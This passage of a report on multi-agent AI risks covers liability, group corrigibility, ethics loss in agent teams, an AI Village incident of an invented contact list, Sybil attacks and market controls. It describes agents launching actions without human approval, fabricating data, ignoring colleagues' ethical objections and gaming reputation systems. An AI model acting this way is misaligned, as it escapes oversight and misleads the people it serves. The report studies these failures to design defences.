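Officials have mostly offered guidance or asked questions. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability. In July 2025, the Law Commission of England and Wales warned in a discussion paper that autonomous systems could cause harm for which no person was liable, and raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality. Such a system would need money or insurance for its victims to collect damages from it. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, keeps humans accountable.

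### Who should bear the loss?

One view is that the deployer, the company that puts an agent to work, should pay. It chooses the agent's permissions, profits from its use and deals with the customer. The rule also spares the customer from having to find out which supplier made the mistake. But a small travel company can't inspect or retrain the model it rents, and it may have no bargaining power over the model's developer.

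The case for making the developer pay is that only the developer can correct some faults. Shapira and colleagues consider prompt injection a structural weakness of language models, so a travel company can limit the damage but can't remove the cause. Liability would give developers a financial reason to work on it. But a developer sells the same model for thousands of purposes and doesn't know what access each customer will give it. For example, the developer of Ash's model could neither see nor stop the laboratory's decision to give Ash full control of its computer.

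A third candidate is the platform, such as a marketplace where agents find each other. It can check its members' identities, keep records of both sides of a deal and hold back payment until a dispute is settled, much as card companies already reverse some payments. It could also spread occasional losses across many transactions. But agents that find each other through an open protocol may have no platform between them, and a platform that had to pay for every failure might admit only large, established companies.

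For small consumer purchases, the strongest arguments favour making the company that sold the service pay the customer first and letting it recover the money from its suppliers. The customer then wouldn't have to wait for an investigation that could easily cost more than the €240 ticket. The refund also wouldn't depend on software that finds the faulty step in fewer than half of long records. And one company would face the whole expected loss of €12, so the €6 check would be worth buying.

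Such a rule would still need work for cases like the Lisbon trip. The traveller dealt with the company behind her assistant, but she may have paid it a flat monthly fee and paid the travel company for the trip. Her assistant left out the deadline, so making the travel company refund her would punish it even though it had followed its instructions. Charging the assistant's company would put the loss on the company whose agent made the mistake, but a service that costs a few euros a month couldn't cover many such losses without raising its price or refusing to buy non-refundable tickets.

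## What reduces these failures, and who is in a position to apply it?

AI companies mostly test each new model on its own and publish the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Anderson found in August 2026 that these cards covered very few tests of groups: Vending-Bench Arena, and some basic tests of group ability in the card for Claude Opus 5. This gap matters because a group of safe agents is not always safe. Measures that work on a whole group are harder to apply because often no single company controls all the agents in it.

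### Safe agents in an unsafe group

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents can each be corrigible alone but not together.

They begin with one agent that doesn't know whether an action will do good or harm. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. The human knows the action's true value, so waiting gives some protection against a harmful one. But the human sometimes chooses wrongly, and a confident enough agent will prefer to decide for itself. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the value follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is. The agent waits if:

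−σ² ÷ 2β ≤ μ ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

When σ and β are both 1, it waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. These are the results the first agent expects:

| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent scraps its campaign |
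|---|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| First agent scraps its campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first agent prefers to wait only if the second scraps its campaign. Otherwise, waiting would let the manager run the second campaign alone, and the first agent expects that campaign to lose money. By launching, the first agent takes 40% of the budget away from it. The second agent then does better by launching too (0.10) than by waiting (0.03), so both launch without asking.

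This can't happen if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, because the other campaign then adds the same amount whatever the first agent does and so doesn't affect its choice. But a small departure from that rule can be enough. If running both brought a bonus of 0.15, an agent that valued its own campaign at 0.40 would value it at 0.55 when the other launched, which is above the limit of 0.5.

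The result shows that the problem is possible but doesn't show that it is common. The model has two agents that choose at the same moment, can't communicate and never revise their beliefs. They calculate expected values exactly, which language models don't, and the differences in the example are small. The agents must also be able to launch without the manager's approval. A company can remove that ability from its own agents, but not from another company's.

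*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested groups of language models on 12 tasks. In ten of them, agents with different roles in a simulated consultancy emailed each other to solve a business problem, such as raising a bank's profits. Each problem had led a real company into trouble with a US regulator. In the other two, a team of programming agents built a news recommendation system or a policy for treating patients with suspected sepsis.

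Groups of agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than a single agent did, but followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude less closely. Human raters scored the ethics of 74 consultancy proposals from 0 to 1 without knowing whether a group or a single agent had written each one. The groups' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' averaged 0.72. Single agents refused more tasks, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap that an AI grader measured between groups and single agents.

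Splitting up the work seems to have been one cause. An agent asked only for a financial forecast tended not to consider whether the plan was ethical, while an agent working alone saw the whole problem. Some agents in the groups raised concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

A newer model, Opus 4.5, greatly reduced the problem in two of the three settings. The groups' ethics penalty fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. The GPT models showed a gap in only some scenarios or in none. Shen and colleagues designed the tasks so that profit and ethics would conflict, so the results don't show how groups behave in ordinary work. Good training of individual agents can evidently carry over to a group, but a developer has to test the group to find out whether it has.

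### Three degrees of control

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian Government in August 2026, sorts these problems by who governs the agents.

| Who governs | Failures it stresses | Main measures | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Lost details, spreading errors, false agreement, leaked data | Standard forms for handovers, narrow permissions, checks against the original request, tests of the whole system | That organisation |
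| Several organisations share rules | Terms with different meanings, unauthorised deals, collusion, exhausted resources | Common definitions, joint tests, reputation records, quotas, automatic halts | Each organisation for its own agents, and the marketplace or the members jointly for the rest |
| Nobody governs the whole | Fake identities, corrupted shared tools, a few agents dominating shared services | Distrust by default, spending limits, signed tools, public identity and reputation systems | Each organisation for its own agents, and standards bodies, governments and groups of operators for the rest |

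The problems accumulate down the table, and each organisation has less power to fix them on its own. A company can also move down the table without meaning to. If it builds a customer service agent for people and a customer sends an AI assistant instead, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern.

In one of the report's examples, a buyer authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit during several days of negotiation to the $10,000 it had meant. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the order were internal to one company, staff could reverse it, but here the seller may already have acted on it, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check its authority again before closing the deal, and the marketplace could have allowed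 a cooling-off period.

### Better handovers and more independent checks

A standard form can prevent some handover errors. If the flight booking form had a required field for the latest arrival time, the booking agent would have seen a blank and asked about it before buying the late flight to Lisbon. But the designer has to think of the field in advance, and both sides have to read it the same way. In another of the institute's examples, a buyer orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, and the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July.

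Checks add less protection when the checkers make the same mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which three agents sorted cases. The agents were wrong together 3.53 times as often as they would have been with independent errors, and 57.2% of the errors occurred when they agreed. A company that sent a human only the cases where the agents disagreed would have missed more than half of the errors.

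Reviewers can also be too passive. In one of Shen and colleagues' software teams, an agent proposed an approach that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The reviewer had written a more balanced program but approved the proposal anyway. Adding reviews alone did not close the gap between groups and single agents.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that agents give their answers before they see anyone else's. It also suggests mixing models from different companies, but that did not prevent the failure in its best real example. In 2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in the public experiment AI Village when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent looking for the list created an empty file with its name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people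 repeatedly told them there was no list. Labelling the file with its creator and source would have addressed the mistake more directly than using a greater variety of models.

Human reviewers need checking too, because people who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them. A company can slip known errors into these requests and count how many its reviewers catch. If they miss too many, the company can slow the agents down, add reviewers or let software approve low-risk actions that are easy to undo.

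### Testing the whole group

In a group test, all the agents interact for many rounds in a simulated environment. The testers start with a few agents and limited permissions, then add more as the results justify it. They also deliberately introduce faults, such as a subagent that doesn't respond or two tools that return contradictory results, and see whether the group recovers. For the Lisbon trip, they could delete the noon deadline from the assistant's message and see whether any agent asks about it.

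Such tests are expensive. The number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents, and testers have to repeat each run because the same starting point can lead to different results. They usually simplify the environment to keep the cost down, which makes the results a weaker guide to real use. Results also go out of date, since a booking agent that worked well among five competitors may fail six months later when there are fifty.

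A company can test its own agents in groups, but it can't test another company's. It can build stand-ins for the agents it expects its own to meet, though it may guess wrongly about how they behave. A marketplace is better placed, because it can require members to enter their agents in joint tests. Model developers could also run more group tests before releasing a model, and unlike most of their customers, they can retrain it if it fails.

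### Reputation and cheap identities

A reputation system records how an agent has behaved and shows the record to anyone thinking of dealing with it. An agent that cheats then loses future business. But this works only if the agent can't easily change its name or fake good reviews from customers.

Suppose a selling agent has treated four of its ten customers well, so 40% of its reviews are good. It then creates 90 more accounts, and each leaves a good review, which raises the share to 94%. Creating false identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. The seller could also drop its old name and start again with no record. Both are easy where accounts are free, as on Moltbook, where the average owner had 88 accounts.

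Counting all of one owner's accounts as a single reviewer would defeat the first trick, and tying an agent's record to its owner would defeat the second. Both measures need a reliable way to identify owners. Even a genuine record can be misleading, since an agent may behave well in many small deals to cheat in a large one. A marketplace could therefore treat a hundred €20 sales as weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a €20,000 sale.

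Another problem is that language models give too much weight to praise when they summarise agents' reports about each other. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a reputation system therefore has to reward honest criticism as well as resist false identities, and no system in use in August 2026 did both.

### Deposits and penalties

A fine is little use against an agent whose owner nobody can find. With a deposit, the marketplace already holds the money. If cheating would gain an agent G, and the chance of detection is q, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

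deposit ≥ G ÷ q

For example, if an agent could gain €50 by faking a job and the marketplace catches one fake in four, the deposit has to be at least €200.

A deposit also costs honest agents money when the marketplace makes mistakes. If it wrongly penalised 2% of good work, they would lose an average of €4 per job. At 14%, the rate at which agents underpaid adequate work in Liu and colleagues' market, honest agents would lose €28 per job, which could easily exceed their profit. So large deposits make sense only where somebody can judge the work reliably. They also favour large companies, which can more easily afford to leave money tied up.

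Requiring a deposit for every account would make fake reviews more expensive. A deposit of €200 per account would tie up €18,000 across the dishonest seller's 90 accounts. Tomašev and colleagues have proposed deposits for delegated work, but their framework remains untested.

### Limits and automatic halts

A company can limit how much each of its agents spends, how often it acts and how many subagents it starts. The company can also make subagents shut down when their orchestrator does, so that none keep running unsupervised.

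These limits don't protect a resource that many companies share. Suppose 1,000 agents each keep to a limit of ten requests a minute. Together they can still make 10,000, which would overwhelm a service built for 2,000. The service's operator needs to limit the total, for example by slowing all requests when they reach 1,500 a minute and pausing all but urgent ones at 1,900.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites GovSim, a 2024 experiment in which language models shared resources such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, even though they could have sustained it. A company that tells its agents to take less leaves more for its competitors, so the paper favours quotas or prices that apply to everyone. Research on human communities supports this approach. Some have preserved shared resources for a long time through monitoring,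 enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences.

But a quota doesn't necessarily make agents behave sensibly. In Anthropic's queue experiment, limited capacity led the agents to flood the system with requests. Charging a little for each request, or allotting turns, would probably have worked better than just refusing excess requests.

Delays can help when agents react to each other too quickly. If thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest energy supplier at once, the supplier may raise its price, and they may all switch again. A one-day delay on each switch would give suppliers and people time to respond. If that failed, the marketplace could halt trading, as stock exchanges do. Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash, in which American shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value.

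Exchanges' experience makes automatic halts plausible for agent markets, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold. A low threshold would interrupt honest business, while a high one might trigger a halt too late. The report recommends keeping thresholds secret so that agents can't stay just below them, but secrecy would make it hard for a business to tell whether the operator had halted its agent fairly.

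### Markets designed for agents

Two 2025 papers by Google DeepMind researchers, *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose building many of these measures into the market where agents trade. The market would be bounded and have designed rules, so that a failure would be less likely to spread to the wider economy. Its operator could ration scarce resources by price or quota, monitor the whole market, and halt it in an emergency. The operator could also map which agents influence which others, to detect when a group is becoming capable of something dangerous that no member could do alone.

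One of the researchers' concerns is a cycle in which capable agents make more money, buy more computing power and become more capable still. The first step has some support. Better models got better prices in Anthropic's Project Deal, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a separate study of negotiating agents with a similar result. The rest of the cycle is a prediction. If it happened, the operator could tax or cap what agents accumulate. This is easier for things the operator records itself, such as reputation scores, than for money held elsewhere.

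Critics can reasonably object that monitoring, identity checks and delays make trading slower and more expensive. Many deals between agents are tiny, and rules strict enough for a €20,000 purchase would make no sense for a one-cent request for data. A designed market would therefore need lighter rules for small, reversible transactions.

It would also concentrate power. The operator would decide who may trade, see what everyone pays and be able to stop any business at will. If it also sold its own agents' services, it could use those powers against its competitors. Independent audits, a right of appeal and a ban on the operator competing with its members would help. Several rival markets would limit each operator's power, but no operator could then see a problem that spread across all of them.

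Enforcement may be the hardest part. Sellers that profit from collusion have no reason to report it, so voluntary monitoring would miss the worst offenders. The operator of a bounded market can expel an agent, but the agent's owner can then do business on the open internet. The operator can therefore set rules for those who want access to the market's customers, but rules that apply to everyone have to come from a government.

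### What official bodies have issued

Official guidance still covers individual agents more than groups. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is one of the most detailed government-commissioned documents on interacting agents, but it has no legal force. It makes no policy recommendations, and its disclaimer says that publication does not commit the Australian Government to any course of action.

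For governing single agents, it refers readers to Singapore's voluntary framework of January 2026 and to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which Australia's signals intelligence agency and its Five Eyes partners issued in 2026. It also lists the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, among general standards that companies can use to assess agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, concludes that interactions between agents create additional risks.

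Companies can apply much of this guidance to their own agents now. The largest gaps are in open environments. Technical standards exist for proving an agent's identity, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. The institute compares this with website security before Let's Encrypt, a service that issues free certificates automatically, and suggests that a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents. No one has organized the operators who would have to act together to stop a failure spreading across several platforms. Even if they agreed on a procedure, it isn't clear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted the business of thousands of other companies.
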